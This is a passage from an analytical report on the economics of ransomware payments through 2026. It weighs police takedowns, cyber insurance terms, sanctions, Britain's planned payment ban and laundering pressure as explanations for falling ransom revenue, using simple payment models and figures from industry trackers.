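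The operations could also have reduced payments to groups that the police never touched. Jackie Burns Koven of Chainalysis told The Record that LockBit's seizure and ALPHV's exit scam had made victims and their advisers distrustful, and that the premise for paying had been "shot to hell". That distrust would help the police because affiliates can't escape it by changing brands. But the effect was slow to appear. The payment rate among Coveware's clients rose from 28% to 36% in the quarter after the LockBit seizure and didn't fall below 28% until the last quarter of 2024.

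Koven also said that the groups behind every major attack of 2024 no longer existed. This was too optimistic, since CTIIC's list of that year's major attacks includes one on the Port of Seattle by Rhysida, which published Berlin's data in 2026. Koven was more cautious about the fall in payments, which she called "extremely fragile" because a new group could always take advantage of the situation.

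## The view that insurers, sanctions and payment bans held payments down

On this view, ransomware payments stayed below their 2023 peak partly because insurers covered ransoms less freely, sanctions made some payments illegal, and a few governments banned public bodies from paying. These measures mostly affect victims, by changing what a payment costs and who bears that cost, whereas police act against attackers.

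In the payment rule given earlier, a victim pays when r(1 − s) + c is less than L0 − L1. Insurers set s, the share of the ransom they cover, and can push down the ransom r by supplying negotiators. The security measures they demand lower L0, the loss from refusing. Sanctions and reporting duties raise c, the legal cost of paying, and a ban raises it so high that a law-abiding victim cannot pay. Governments have also acted against the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into cash, but this affects only the attackers.

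### What a cyber policy pays for

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, has published much of the research on insurance and ransomware. In *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues (2023) write that a typical policy covers the ransom, outside experts, lost business and claims from third parties. Most policies reimburse the victim after it pays the ransom, and many require the insurer's written consent before it pays.

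Insurers have two common ways to limit what they contribute to a ransom. A sublimit caps ransomware claims below the policy's overall limit, and coinsurance leaves the victim with a fixed share of the cost. If a policy covers a share q of the ransom up to a sublimit of K, the insured share is

s = min(q, K ÷ r)

Once the sublimit is used up, every extra dollar of ransom comes from the victim, which gives it a strong reason to bargain.

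The table shows different policies applied to the earlier company that doubted the attackers would delete its data. The ransom is still $0.6 million and the legal costs are still $0.1 million.

| Policy | Company's cost of paying | Company's loss prevented | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.7m | $0.5m | Refuse |
| Half the ransom | $0.4m | $0.5m | Pay |
| Half the ransom, with a sublimit of $0.1m | $0.6m | $0.5m | Refuse |
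| Half the ransom and half of other losses | $0.4m | $0.25m | Refuse |

As before, cover for half the ransom persuades the company to pay, but a sublimit reverses the decision. Cover for the company's other losses also reverses it, because refusing then costs the company less. In *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) found opinion divided on whether insured victims are more likely to pay. Their model suggests that both sides can be right, depending on how long the attack interrupts business, what restoration costs and whether the attackers took sensitive data.

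The insurer's interest can differ from the victim's. Suppose the company trusted the attackers, so that payment would prevent $0.8 million of harm. An insurer that covered half of everything except the legal costs would spend $0.3 million on the ransom and save $0.4 million, while the company would neither gain nor lose by paying. One broker told MacColl and colleagues that a client's refusal to pay can often cost the insurer a lot more than payment would.

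### How insurers tightened their terms after 2020

In the 2010s, insurers competed so fiercely for customers that they dropped most of their security requirements. One underwriter recalled that a company could answer no to every question on the application form and still get cover. Ransomware claims among clients of the insurance broker Aon then rose 323% between the start of 2019 and the end of 2021. Ransomware made up 75% of American cyber claims in 2020, according to one industry report, and many of the largest American insurers lost money on cyber policies in 2020 and 2021.

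From about early 2021, insurers raised premiums, added exclusions and sublimits, and demanded better security. The security requirements probably matter most. Insurers commonly ask for a second login check besides a password, and for backups that attackers cannot reach. According to MacColl and colleagues, most policyholders had no credible offline backups when ransomware claims began to rise sharply. In the Dutch police cases, working backups had by far the clearest effect on whether victims refused to pay. But MacColl and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the overall effect of the stricter requirements on attacks remained to be seen.

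Insurers also influence what happens after an attack. A victim usually calls a hotline, often run by a law firm, which recommends investigators and negotiators that the insurer has approved. This helps small companies most, since large ones often already have such experts on call. The experts may find a free decryption key or a way to repair damaged backups, and cover for lost business gives the victim time to look for these. A director at a recovery firm that had managed hundreds of negotiations said delaying the decision by even a few days makes payment less likely.

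The timing only partly fits this explanation. Payments fell sharply in 2022, as the stricter terms took effect, but more than doubled to a record in 2023. In November 2026, when few victims were paying, Trent described insurance prices as still soft and capacity as expanding. The stricter terms could have had a lasting effect, since a company may well keep the backups it bought to satisfy an insurer even after premiums fall, but they were clearly not enough by themselves to keep payments down.

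Insurers can also influence only the companies they cover. A British government survey in 2023 found that 30% of businesses had some form of cyber insurance and only 7% had a dedicated policy. Insurance is probably much more common among the large companies that pay the biggest ransoms.

### Whether insurance feeds ransoms

The best-known example cited against insurers is Lake City, Florida, which paid attackers about $460,000 in 2019. The city paid a $10,000 deductible, and its insurer covered the rest, almost 98%. ProPublica reported that the insurer had recommended payment as the cheaper course, and a city spokesperson said the insurer had made the decision for the city. Critics conclude that insurers make payment too easy, which raises ransoms and funds more attacks. Trent argues that insurers and recovery firms together give criminals a reliable buyer of last resort.

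MacColl and colleagues found no compelling evidence that insured victims are much more likely to pay. Almost everyone they interviewed, including incident responders who blamed the insurance industry for the growth of ransomware, agreed that insurers do not advise victims whether to pay. Someone directly involved in the Lake City case told them that the insurer had not attended the decision-making meetings, and that the spokesperson had mistaken an outside lawyer's advice for the insurer's.

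This evidence is limited because many of the interviewees worked for insurers or for firms that insurers hire, and most of the interviews date from late 2021 and early 2022. An insurer can also make payment more likely without recommending it. It chooses the firms on the panel, and MacColl and colleagues accept that those firms' advice might reflect the insurer's preferences.

Insurers rarely stop a payment. They told MacColl and colleagues that they authorise ransoms only as a last resort, but policies seldom define what a victim must try first. One American broker had yet to see an insurer overrule a client who had decided to pay. Some insurers, however, insist on bringing the ransom down before they consent. In one ransom note, LockBit complained that "sneaky" insurers disrupt negotiations by never paying the maximum in the contract.

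Insurance may therefore affect the size of ransoms more than the number of victims who pay. Attackers sometimes find a victim's policy among the stolen files and base their demand on it. In the Dutch estimates reported earlier, insurance was also associated with larger payments but had no clear effect on the odds of paying. But MacColl and colleagues think critics have exaggerated how often attackers seek out insured companies.

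GuidePoint's recent figures suggest that insured victims often refuse to pay. Hinton notes that many of the firm's negotiation clients carry insurance, yet only about a fifth of all its clients paid in the third quarter of 2026. Those who paid gave an average of $321,000, compared with $240,000 a year earlier. The average across all cases, including those where nobody paid, fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. But GuidePoint handled few cases and does not separate insured clients from the rest.

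Kidnap insurers have gone much further than cyber insurers to limit payments. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* describes how they take control of negotiations, reward good practice and stop firms from competing on terms that would destabilise the market. They aim for ransom discipline, keeping payments low and predictable so that kidnapping does not attract more criminals. Cyber insurers have struggled to agree even on minimum security standards, and one that imposed strict conditions alone might lose customers to a more lenient rival. RUSI's *No evidence organizations with cyberinsurance more likely to pay ransom* (2023) concludes overall that insurance neither drives the ransomware epidemic nor instils ransom discipline across the market.

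### Sanctions when the attacker is anonymous

American sanctions forbid payments to listed people and groups. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers the sanctions, warned in October 2020 that they apply to ransoms, and updated the warning in September 2021. A victim can face a civil penalty even if it did not know, and had no reason to know, that the recipient was on the list. The warning also covers insurers, negotiators and banks that help with a payment. OFAC treats good security and a prompt, complete report to law enforcement as reasons for leniency.

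Under strict liability, uncertainty about the attacker's identity raises the expected cost of paying. In the original example, the company could prevent $0.8 million of harm by paying, at a cost of $0.7 million. If its lawyers saw a 5% chance that the attacker was under sanctions, and expected a $3 million penalty in that case, c would rise by $0.15 million. Paying would then cost $0.85 million, more than the harm it prevented, and the company would refuse.

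Insurers make sanctions more effective because they will not reimburse a payment to someone they suspect is on a sanctions list. Suspicion of a sanctions link therefore both raises c and reduces s to zero. According to MacColl and colleagues, insurers usually approve whatever payment the victim chooses, and a possible breach of sanctions is the main exception. Specialist payment firms check for sanctions links before they send any cryptocurrency, but a small company without insurance may not know that it needs to.

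Attackers have responded to sanctions by changing names. After the United States sanctioned the Russian group Evil Corp in 2019, the group used a series of differently named ransomware programs. In 2022, researchers at Mandiant linked a cluster of attackers with ties to Evil Corp to LockBit's software. This is good evidence that sanctions made ransoms harder to collect, since the group would otherwise have had little reason to hide. But an affiliate under sanctions can get around them by working through an unlisted service, at least until investigators connect the two.

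Governments now use sanctions to do more than block payments. Britain also wants them to expose criminals' identities and damage trust in the services they share, according to RUSI's *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce*. The 2024 sanctions on LockBit's leader had the same purposes. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) reports that Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024. But enforcement against those who pay has been slow. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026.

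The effect of sanctions on total payments is hard to isolate. Allan Liska of Recorded Future told Chainalysis that OFAC's 2021 warning helped explain the drop in payments in 2022, but the warning was still in force in 2023, when payments peaked. Sanctions probably reduced payments to particular groups much more than they reduced total payments.

### Bans and reporting duties already in force

North Carolina was the first American state to ban public bodies from paying ransoms. Its law, passed in late 2021, covers state agencies, local governments and public schools, and also forbids them to communicate with the attackers. Florida followed in July 2022 with a law that bans payments by state agencies, counties and municipalities, including Lake City, and requires them to report a ransomware attack within 12 hours.

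Attacks on public bodies in both states continued. In 2024 the RansomHub group stole data from Florida's Department of Health and published it. Later that year, a hacker stole pupils' records from PowerSchool, a company that supplies software to schools across North America. North Carolina's ban prevented its schools from paying but did not cover PowerSchool, which paid to have the data deleted. In May 2025 extortionists used data from the same theft to threaten school districts, including some in North Carolina.

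These cases do not show whether attacks became rarer, and no one seems to have carefully compared either state with similar states before and after its ban. Counting victims on leak sites would be a misleading way to do so. For example, if attackers hit 100 public bodies a year, 30 might pay and stay off the sites while the other 70 appear there. If a ban cut attacks to 80 and nobody paid, all 80 victims could appear. The number of listed victims would then rise by 14% even though attacks had fallen by 20%.

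DCOD credits bans on payments by public bodies in North Carolina and Britain with speeding up the shift towards openly refusing to pay. Britain's ban was not in force, and North Carolina's covers only public bodies in one state, so neither can explain much of a worldwide decline. A ban can also change what victims announce more than what they pay. A city council that would have refused quietly can now announce that the law gave it no choice, which adds a refusal to any database built from public statements.

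National governments have mostly been more cautious. The Counter Ransomware Initiative, an alliance of governments that began at a White House meeting in 2021, issued a pledge in 2023 that institutions under members' national authority should not pay ransoms. The pledge carries no penalty and does not cover companies or many local bodies.

Australia has instead required disclosure since 30 May 2025. Businesses with a yearly turnover above A$3 million and operators of critical infrastructure must report a ransom within 72 hours of paying it. This adds little to c, because victims can still pay. The main benefit is that the reports could eventually fill some of the gaps in the payment records.

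### Britain's plan as of December 2026

Britain has announced a wider ban than either American state's but had not made it law by early December 2026. The Home Office began consulting in January 2025 on three proposals: a ban for the public sector and regulated critical infrastructure, a system of checks before other victims could pay, and a duty to report attacks. SC Magazine UK reported that 72% of respondents supported the ban and 68% thought it would reduce the money going to ransomware criminals.

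The government confirmed the ban in July 2025 and promised to develop the other two measures. On 3 December 2026 it announced a narrower version.

| Measure | Plan in July 2025 | Plan in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment ban | Public sector and critical infrastructure | Public sector and critical infrastructure |
| Payments by other victims | Notify officials before paying | Disclose after paying |
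| Duty to report attacks | All organisations | Medium and large organisations |

None of these measures was in force. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reported that the government intends to include them in the National Security Bill, which the King announced in May 2026. Martin still called the bill "forthcoming" in December, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* noted that the government had given no timetable. Payments that breach sanctions are already illegal.

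Organisations required to report would have to do so within 72 hours of discovering an attack and send a further report after 28 days. Small firms could report voluntarily, as more than 300 businesses did in the past year. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites BBC reporting that the ban would also cover extortion based only on data theft and that violators could face fines.

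The most important change is the removal of the check before payment. Under the earlier plan, a company that wanted to pay would have had to tell officials, who could have blocked a payment that breached sanctions. The wait might also have given the company time to find another way to recover. A report after the payment can help investigators trace the money, but it comes too late to affect that victim's decision.

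The government's main argument for the ban is that criminals will leave hospitals and councils alone if those bodies cannot pay. Attackers can recognise a school or a council, but the government will not publish a list of the infrastructure companies the ban covers. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who could not tell whether a victim was allowed to pay, and received no answer. Many attackers also take whatever access they can get. If a ban covered one in ten British targets and attackers chose British targets at random, it would lower their expected income from those attacks by only about a tenth, even if everyone obeyed. Zorz reports doubts raised at a RUSI workshop about whether the ban would have much effect, because Britain has such a small share of the world's victims.

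### The argument over a general ban

A ban on all ransom payments would address what Trent calls a collective-action problem, which no victim can solve alone. A company that refuses to pay bears all the resulting losses, while every future target benefits from the criminals' lower income. If a ban stopped everyone from paying, attacks would have no financial purpose and would presumably become much rarer.

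A ban that only some victims obeyed would do much less to deter attacks. An attack is profitable on average when the chance of payment times the expected ransom exceeds the cost of the attack. Suppose an attack costs $5,000, including bought access, and victims who pay hand over $250,000. The attacker breaks even if only 2% of victims pay. A ban that cut the payment rate from 20% to 5% would reduce expected income per attack from $50,000 to $12,500, leaving a profit of $7,500.

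Victims might also pay in secret, which would hide payments from the police and from FinCEN's count, so a recorded fall could be partly false. Attackers could then threaten to report the victim to the authorities for paying. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, respondents to the British consultation worried about "revictimising victims" and about the liability of banks that unknowingly process an illegal ransom.

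Refusing to pay could bankrupt some companies. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* reports that the Home Office acknowledged its proposals might most affect small businesses that cannot afford specialist insurance or recovery experts. Negotiators from Sygnia, an incident-response firm, told TechRepublic that some attackers might respond to a ban with more aggressive or personal threats. These negotiators have a commercial interest in keeping negotiation legal, but attackers already threaten executives when ordinary pressure fails.

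Hospitals are the hardest case for a payment ban. In June 2024, attackers disabled the systems of Synnovis, which analyses blood and other samples for the National Health Service. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025). A manager who believed that paying for a decryption key would restore such services sooner would find it very hard to obey a ban. Slaughter and May reported that the government was still considering how to treat suppliers, which include companies like Synnovis.

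An exemption for emergencies would ease that pressure, but if hospitals could pay when lives were at risk, attackers would have a reason to put lives at risk. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that Britain's ban would have "national security exemptions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say*. Narrower exemptions would weaken the deterrent less, but the government would have to accept more harm when an attack succeeds.

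James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT told Infosecurity Magazine that many public bodies already have a policy of not paying, and that gangs would probably respond to a public-sector ban by attacking organisations it didn't cover. If he is right on both points, such a ban would prevent few payments and move some attacks elsewhere. MacColl and colleagues opposed a general ban in 2023, preferring to give victims more ways to recover without paying. This approach seems safer while so many victims lack working backups, but it gives up the chance of removing the gangs' incentive altogether.

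### Making ransoms harder to spend

Pressure on laundering reduces how much of a ransom the attacker keeps. If launderers' fees, seizures and discounts take a share h of a ransom r, the attacker keeps r(1 − h). This does not change the victim's decision about whether to pay, so it can reduce payments only by persuading criminals to attack less or give up.

For years, governments have acted against exchanges that handle criminal money. In July 2017, FinCEN fined the exchange BTC-e $110 million for facilitating ransomware and drug sales. In September 2024, German police seized 47 exchange services that let customers swap currencies without proving who they were. The police also obtained customer and transaction data and left a message warning users that they had it. A week later, the US Treasury sanctioned Cryptex, an exchange that it said had received more than $51.2 million in ransomware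 proceeds. That is about 1% of the ransoms Chainalysis counted from 2020 to 2024, so the direct effect of losing one exchange was small. The fear that police might already control any similar service could matter more.

Authorities also targeted mixers, which combine many people's coins to hide where each came from. Police took down ChipMixer in March 2023, and the United States sanctioned Sinbad that November. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* found that ransomware groups used mixers less in 2024 and relied more on bridges, which move value from one blockchain to another. It also found that the groups left large sums in their own wallets instead of cashing out. Chainalysis attributed this mainly to caution, as the police operations had made criminals less sure where they could safely send their money.

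The worries about tainted coins in The Gentlemen's chats support this explanation, but a simpler one is that the price of bitcoin more than doubled during 2024, which gave criminals a good reason to hold their coins even if they felt safe. Holding also doesn't lower the yearly totals, which include a ransom as soon as it reaches the attacker. The pressure on exchanges could still explain lower payments if it had driven attackers away, but the number of claimed victims rose by half the following year.

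## The view that revenue has paused, not peaked

Ransomware payments fell by about 40% in 2022, which experts attributed mainly to victims refusing to pay. In 2023 payments more than doubled to a record. This reversal is the main reason to doubt that revenue has peaked for good. Attacks are already at record levels, so a moderate recovery in the payment rate or the size of ransoms could push revenue past its 2023 peak. Revenue would have to grow by about 39% from the $900 million that Chainalysis expects to eventually count for 2025.

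### The fall of 2022 and the record of 2023

Chainalysis initially reported that ransomware revenue fell 40.3% in 2022. It has since raised its totals for both 2021 and 2022, which makes the fall 42%, larger than the 29% drop in 2024.

Chainalysis' *Ransomware Revenue Down As More Victims Refuse to Pay* (2023) argued that attacks had fallen much more slowly than ransomware revenue. Allan Liska found that the number of names on leak sites had dropped by only 10.4%. Coveware reported that 41% of its clients paid in 2022, down from 76% in 2019. Liska and Coveware's chief executive, Bill Siegel, pointed to sanctions, stricter insurers and better backups, much the same reasons analysts give for low payments today. Chainalysis hoped revenue would keep falling in 2023 if more organisations took these precautions.

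Some of the causes were temporary. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments doubled to more than $1 billion in 2023* (2024), the war in Ukraine diverted several gangs into espionage or destructive attacks, and evidence linking gangs to the Russian state made some victims afraid that paying would break sanctions. Conti, the highest earner of 2021, publicly backed the Russian government in February 2022. Its leaked chats then suggested ties to Russia's Federal Security Service, which is under American sanctions. Many victims and response firms decided that paying Conti was too risky, and the group announced its closure in May.

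Conti's members kept working after the group ended. Chainalysis traced one former affiliate to four other kinds of ransomware, including Hive and LockBit, and linked Conti's leader to Royal and several other brands. Siegel thought the whole ransomware trade had "maybe a couple hundred" core members who kept changing names. Victims would not pay Conti, but the same people could soon collect ransoms under other names.

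Both attacks and ransoms grew in 2023. Liska recorded a 70% rise in publicly reported attacks. Many gangs concentrated on large organisations, a strategy known as big-game hunting, and payments of $1 million or more made up a growing share of the total. Clop earned over $100 million from the MOVEit thefts, and in June it took nearly 45% of all ransom payments. Coveware's estimates imply that 50 to 75 of its victims paid, which would make the average payment at least $1.3 million.

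Reports from American banks confirm the rebound. The Atlanta Fed notes that reported incidents rose by 25% and the total paid by 77%, so the average amount per incident rose by just over 40%. Yet victims refused to pay more often in 2023 than in 2022, according to Chainalysis payment rates cited in Computing. A falling payment rate therefore limits revenue only if attackers cannot make up for it with more victims or larger ransoms.

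The comparison with 2022 has limits, however, because that fall in payments lasted only one year. Payments stayed well below their peak in both 2024 and 2025, even though the number of claimed victims rose 50% in 2025. Conti's members had moved to new brands by 2023, and affiliates of LockBit and ALPHV had at least as long to do the same by the end of 2025. If the loss of a few brands were the only thing holding payments down, revenue should have begun to recover by then.

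### How a few payments move the total

Early in 2024, one company paid Dark Angels $75 million, the largest ransom then on record. According to Krebs on Security (2024), the group works without affiliates and attacks one target at a time. It often avoids encrypting a victim's systems, because a company that stops operating attracts attention. It typically steals 10 to 100 terabytes of data from a large business, and copying that much can take days or weeks.

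Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Got Record Ransom of $75 Million for Cencora Breach* (2024) identified the victim as Cencora, an American drug distributor. Its unnamed sources said the company paid in three bitcoin instalments in March, after the hackers first demanded $150 million. The anonymous investigator ZachXBT published details of three transactions from that month, according to TechTarget, but Cencora declined to comment. Chainalysis accepts that Dark Angels received the money, so the payment is better established than the victim's identity.

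Chainalysis had counted just over $450 million in payments for the first half of 2024, according to The Block's *Hacking group Dark Angels received $75 million in bitcoin* (2024), and that one ransom, paid to Dark Angels, made up about a sixth of it. Five more payments of the same size would raise a yearly total of $900 million above the 2023 record. But the 2024 total fell sharply even with the record ransom included, as CFO Dive (2025) points out, which supports the view that revenue has peaked. Without that ransom, the revised fall would have been 35% instead of 29%.

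Coveware's averages are even more sensitive to large payments, because few of its clients pay in any quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, a handful of very large payments, some of them from law firms, nearly tripled the average to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. Coveware's percentages for its clients' industries and sizes all fit a total of 99 cases. If 19% of those clients paid, there were about 19 payments. If 16 of those averaged $400,000, the other three would have to average just under $10 million to produce the published average.

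The pattern reversed in the third quarter, when the average fell to $1.03 million and the median rose to $400,000. Coveware's James Finlay had told ASCII.jp that the earlier rise in the average reflected a shift towards large, wealthy victims. In October, Coveware said large companies were less willing to pay millions when their systems still worked. Both observations may be right, but with about 20 payments a quarter, a few unusual cases could explain either change.

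Coveware's clients paid an average of roughly $210,000 per case in the third quarter, counting those who paid nothing. This was well below the previous quarter's $357,000 but more than double the $87,000 of a year earlier, when payments had dropped. If payments to ransomware groups overall followed the same pattern, third-quarter revenue would have been far higher than a year before. Nobody can check this yet, because Chainalysis usually publishes its first estimate for a year early in the next one.

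It is also unclear whether attackers have returned to big-game hunting. In The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*, Jackie Burns Koven of Chainalysis said they probably had not, and that the higher median payment in 2025 more likely reflected a few unusually large ransoms. Her explanation of the median is doubtful, because a few large ransoms can greatly raise an average but barely move a median. In the second quarter of 2026, companies with more than 10,000 employees made up 19.2% of Coveware's cases, up from the first quarter. Coveware still thought the overall pattern looked more like high-volume extortion than pure big-game hunting.

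Several large victims have also refused to pay. Help Net Security reports that Manchester Airports Group apparently declined to pay after a breach exposed data on about 8.7 million customers. Fairlife, a dairy company owned by Coca-Cola, reportedly received a $15 million demand, and its data later appeared online, which suggests that it didn't pay either. Refusals are easier to observe than secret payments, so these cases can't rule out another ransom like the one Cencora allegedly paid.

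### Record claims and what they count

The number of claimed victims rose steeply in 2026. The table shows Check Point Research's counts, taken from its reports *The State of Ransomware* (2026) and *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026), as well as from *India among top 10 ransomware hit nations in Q3 2025, says Checkpoint* and Help Net Security.

| Quarter | Claimed victims | Active groups | Share of the ten largest |
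|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1,592 | 85 | – |
| Q1 2026 | 2,122 | 71 | 71% |
| Q2 2026 | 2,139 | 93 (later given as 91) | well over half |
| Q3 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 49% |

Ransomware groups claimed 78% more victims in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The trade had also fragmented again after consolidating at the start of the year. Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*, describes the combination of record victim numbers and record-low concentration as new. Claims kept rising in the autumn, when Comparitech counted 1,040 in October and 1,122 in November, both monthly records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026).

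Claims can rise faster than attacks because ransomware groups write their own victim lists. In July the group DeadLock published most of its victims in a single batch, apparently from older cases it had never listed. Other groups have reposted old victims or copied names from rivals. New gangs have good reason to exaggerate because they must look dangerous to victims and successful to affiliates. In the third quarter, 42 gangs made their first known claims. One newcomer, N0n, claimed 180 victims in November but had named only 124 of them when Comparitech published its count.

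Victims have confirmed few of these attacks. Comparitech found confirmation for 247 of its 2,627 claims in the third quarter, or about 9%, and for 74 of the 1,122 in November. The unconfirmed claims may still be true, because many companies never discuss an attack publicly, and others wait months to do so. ZeroFox, another firm that tracks the gangs, expects unverified or exaggerated claims to become routine in 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026).

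Ransomware trackers disagree about what to count. For the same quarter, ZeroFox logged at least 2,381 incidents, about 450 fewer than Check Point Research. Check Point Research and Comparitech both ranked Qilin first, while Nord Security put The Gentlemen ahead.

False claims probably don't account for the whole rise. If every claim in the third quarter of 2025 was genuine, 44% of the claims a year later would have to be false for the number of attacks not to have grown. Liska found a higher share of false claims on LockBit's site after the police operation, but LockBit was then trying to hide its collapse. Incident responders are also dealing with a wider range of attackers. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that the response firm S-RM dealt with 67 groups, up from 58 the year before. In Coveware's cases, no group had more than 6%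 of the market in the third quarter of 2026.

### A return to encryption and other adaptations

If victims will no longer pay for a promise to delete data, attackers can go back to locking victims' systems, as Coveware expects some groups to do. Ransomnews's figures, as reported by DCOD, offer some support for this. Akira received payment in nearly 19% of its cases with a known outcome. Across all groups, the share was 14% since 2018 and just under 9% in the first eight months of 2026. Akira completely locks its victims' machines, but it also targets mid-sized companies, so encryption may explain only part of the difference.

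The change may already have begun. Encryption became more common in Sophos's *State of Ransomware* (2026) survey, although it became less common in Coveware's cases. Timing may be one reason for the difference, because Sophos collected its answers between January and March and so missed the later attacks on law firms. Its survey also covers only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees.

Encryption has to earn enough to justify the extra work. Suppose that 15% of victims pay when attackers only steal data and 21% pay when they also encrypt it, with the same average ransom. Attacks with encryption would then bring in 40% more on average. If a gang could carry out 100 thefts in a year, but the extra work of encryption cut that to fewer than 72 attacks, it would earn more from theft alone.

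Backups make encryption less worthwhile for attackers. It would work best against organisations whose backups are poor or slow to restore, which may be why analysts expect only some groups to switch to it.

Google Cloud expects attackers to adapt to lower profits, possibly by choosing different targets, stealing more data, making harsher threats, or finding other ways to make money from networks they have already entered. The response firm Arete told Chainalysis that some gangs have begun to study stolen files so that they can tell victims exactly what harm publication would do. This could make theft profitable again without encryption, at least against victims with damaging secrets. Money made in other ways, such as by selling access or data, would not count as ransom revenue, so criminals could recover their income without ransom revenue passing the ceiling.

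### More attackers and cheaper access

The usual reply to the record attack numbers is that more attackers are sharing a similar sum. Claimed victims rose by 50% in 2025, while payments fell by 8% on the first estimate, though a revised estimate may show a rise of about 1%. Income per claimed victim therefore fell by 33% to 39%. Corsin Camichel of eCrime.ch told Chainalysis that attackers seemed to be "working harder for diminishing returns".

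Income per group appears to have fallen too. Dividing the $892 million paid in 2024 by the 51 groups active early that year gives about $17 million each. For 2025, dividing $820 million by the 85 groups active in the third quarter gives just under $10 million. These averages are crude because a few groups earn most of the money. The drop may also reflect the rotating names Siegel mentioned, since income per brand falls when the same people operate under more brands, even if nobody earns less.

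The price of access to victims' networks fell from about $1,427 to $439 in three years, which some analysts take as a sign of a crowded market. SANS gives an average of about $671 for 2025. According to Help Net Security, basic access still sold for less than $500 in the third quarter of 2026, but an account with control over a company's whole Windows network cost about $8,000. The oversupply is therefore mostly of cheap access that gives the buyer limited control.

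Darkweb IQ blames oversupply for the falling price of access, but weaker demand may have contributed. Its monthly figures show about 4,470 private offers of access in the first half of 2025 and 4,400 in the second. ZeroFox found that public listings fell from about 620 a quarter in early 2025 to 370 a year later, as police closed forums and brokers moved to private channels. If these counts are roughly complete, prices kept falling during 2025 even though supply did not grow, which is consistent with buyers expecting to earn less from each attack. But brokers may have sold much more in channels that neither firm could see.

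Cheap access also helps attackers survive a period of low income. When access costs a few hundred dollars, a gang can keep trying new victims while it waits for one that will pay millions, even if most refuse to pay. This helps explain why the number of attacks has not fallen even though the return per attack has.

Payments to brokers may give early warning of a recovery. Chainalysis looked at the days in 2025 when brokers received the most money and found that ransom payments tended to rise over the following 30 days. Brokers' income for the year was roughly flat at $14 million, which gave no sign of a coming boom. But Chainalysis expects to find more of these payments, so it could have missed a small increase.

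### Ransom income and the damage to victims

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025 shows how far victims' losses can exceed what criminals earn. It stopped production in several countries and caused an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) in economic damage, the most of any cyber incident in British history. None of that is ransom income, because the money a carmaker and its suppliers lose when production stops doesn't go to the attacker.

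The two amounts can also move in opposite directions. In Sophos's 2026 survey, the median ransom fell while the average recovery cost rose to $1.7 million. A victim who refuses to pay may face a long and expensive recovery, so widespread refusal can reduce criminals' income while leaving large losses. The casino company MGM Resorts, for example, paid no ransom but still suffered heavy losses, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. Rising damage is therefore poor evidence that ransom revenue is about to recover.

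Large losses mean some companies could afford far larger ransoms than attackers now collect. Even the $75 million paid to Dark Angels is only 3% of the damage estimated in the Jaguar Land Rover case. But a company would sensibly pay only to avoid its own future losses, and much of that damage fell on other businesses or would have happened even if the company had paid, because a decryption key can at most help a stopped factory restart sooner.

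## Testing the four explanations against the numbers

The four explanations differ on when payments should have fallen, which victims should have stopped paying, and which part of R = N × p × m should have changed. N is the number of victims, p the share who pay and m the mean payment. The table lists the evidence we would expect if each explanation were the main one.

| Main cause | Timing | Victims most affected | Effect on N, p and m |
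|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' refusal | A gradual decline that began before the 2023 peak | Victims with backups, and victims of theft alone | p falls, and m may fall if victims bargain harder |
| Police operations | A sharp fall after December 2023 | Large companies, if the broken groups had specialised in them | m falls, and p falls if victims stop trusting other groups |
| Insurers, sanctions and bans | Drops after insurers tightened terms in 2021 and after each new rule | Insured companies, and public bodies under a ban | p and m fall for those victims |
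| No lasting limit | A rebound within a year or two | Large companies with damaging secrets | N or m rises enough to outweigh a low p |

No single explanation fits the whole record. Most of the ransomware revenue lost in 2024 came from a drop in very large payments, which fits the police explanation best. In 2025 a smaller share of victims paid, which fits better with victims refusing to pay.

### The timing of the fall in 2024

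Police disrupted ALPHV in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. Yet victims paid $459.8 million in the first half of 2024, 2.38% more than in the first half of 2023, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. Payments slowed by about 34.9% after July. If the takedowns caused the fall, they seem to have taken months to reduce payments.

But the 2.38% rise probably did not happen. It implies that victims paid about $449 million in the first half of 2023. The total for that year is $1.25 billion, which leaves $801 million for the second half, a rise of 78%. According to the same report, payments also fell in the second halves of the previous three years, though less steeply than in late 2024, so they cannot have risen by 78% in late 2023. The $449 million is most likely an early estimate, made before Chainalysis had identified many of the addresses that received money.

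A rough reconstruction of the half-year totals avoids mixing old and new estimates. If payments fell in the second half of 2023, but by less than 34.9%, first-half payments must have totaled between $625 million and $757 million. The 2024 amounts below are based on the year's total of $813.55 million and a 34.9% drop between the halves.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | $625m to $757m | about $493m | down 21% to 35% |
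| Second half | $493m to $625m | about $321m | down 35% to 49% |

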